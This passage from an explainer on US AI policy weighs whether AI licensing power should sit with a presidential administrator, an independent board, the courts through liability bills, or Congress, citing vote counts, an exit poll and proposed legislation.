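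Any strong bill would be hard to pass while Trump is president. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Even if all of them voted together, they would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and 11 senators and up to 31 representatives to override a veto.

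### The case for leaving control with the president

Some people would accept the ruling and choose a single administrator answerable to the president instead of a board. An administrator could respond to an AI emergency in an afternoon, would have direct access to military and intelligence officials, and would not need a quorum. When the head of an ordinary agency leaves, a general law on vacancies provides for an acting official, but it does not cover members of commissions.

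Voters may also be better able to judge a president on AI than on reactors. By the earlier estimate, the chance of core damage across 100 reactors during one presidential term is only about 2 percent. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. If, for illustration, the chance of a serious accident were 10 percent a year, it would be about 34 percent over four years. At those odds, a president would have a selfish reason to be careful.

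Voters have already shown that they care about AI. In one exit poll from the 2026 midterm elections, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two, and many people oppose data centres because of their electricity and water use. A second-term president cannot run again, and a president who bargains privately with AI companies, as the government did over Anthropic's Fable 5, gives voters little to judge. Companies would also have to expect the rules to change with each new president.

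### The case against creating the power at all

The power to license AI could be more dangerous than the models themselves if a president used it to decide which companies may publish which systems. Gorsuch pointed out that the June ruling moved the powers of independent agencies to the president without reducing them. Someone who supported an AI board in 2023, when commissioners still had some protection from removal, could reasonably oppose the same board now.

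Opponents can add that the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. Instead of a board, they could rely on the courts. Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people whose systems are hacked by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Judges and juries would decide each case, and no official could hold back a model in return for a favour. *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*, by the law professor Ashutosh Bhagwat (2025), proposes leaving the decisions to Congress, with expert advisory agencies writing bipartisan bills for it to vote on quickly. A president could veto the bills but could not quietly change them.

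Lawsuits work best for harm that a company can afford to pay for. If an AI system helped someone kill thousands of people, the developer might go bankrupt long before it compensated the victims, and the threat of bankruptcy may not restrain a company that already expects to fail unless it releases its next model. Fast votes in Congress would produce general rules, but someone would still have to decide within days whether a particular model was too dangerous to run. Anthropic's draft would leave that decision to a judge, but nobody could ask the judge to rule until the Commerce Secretary agreed.
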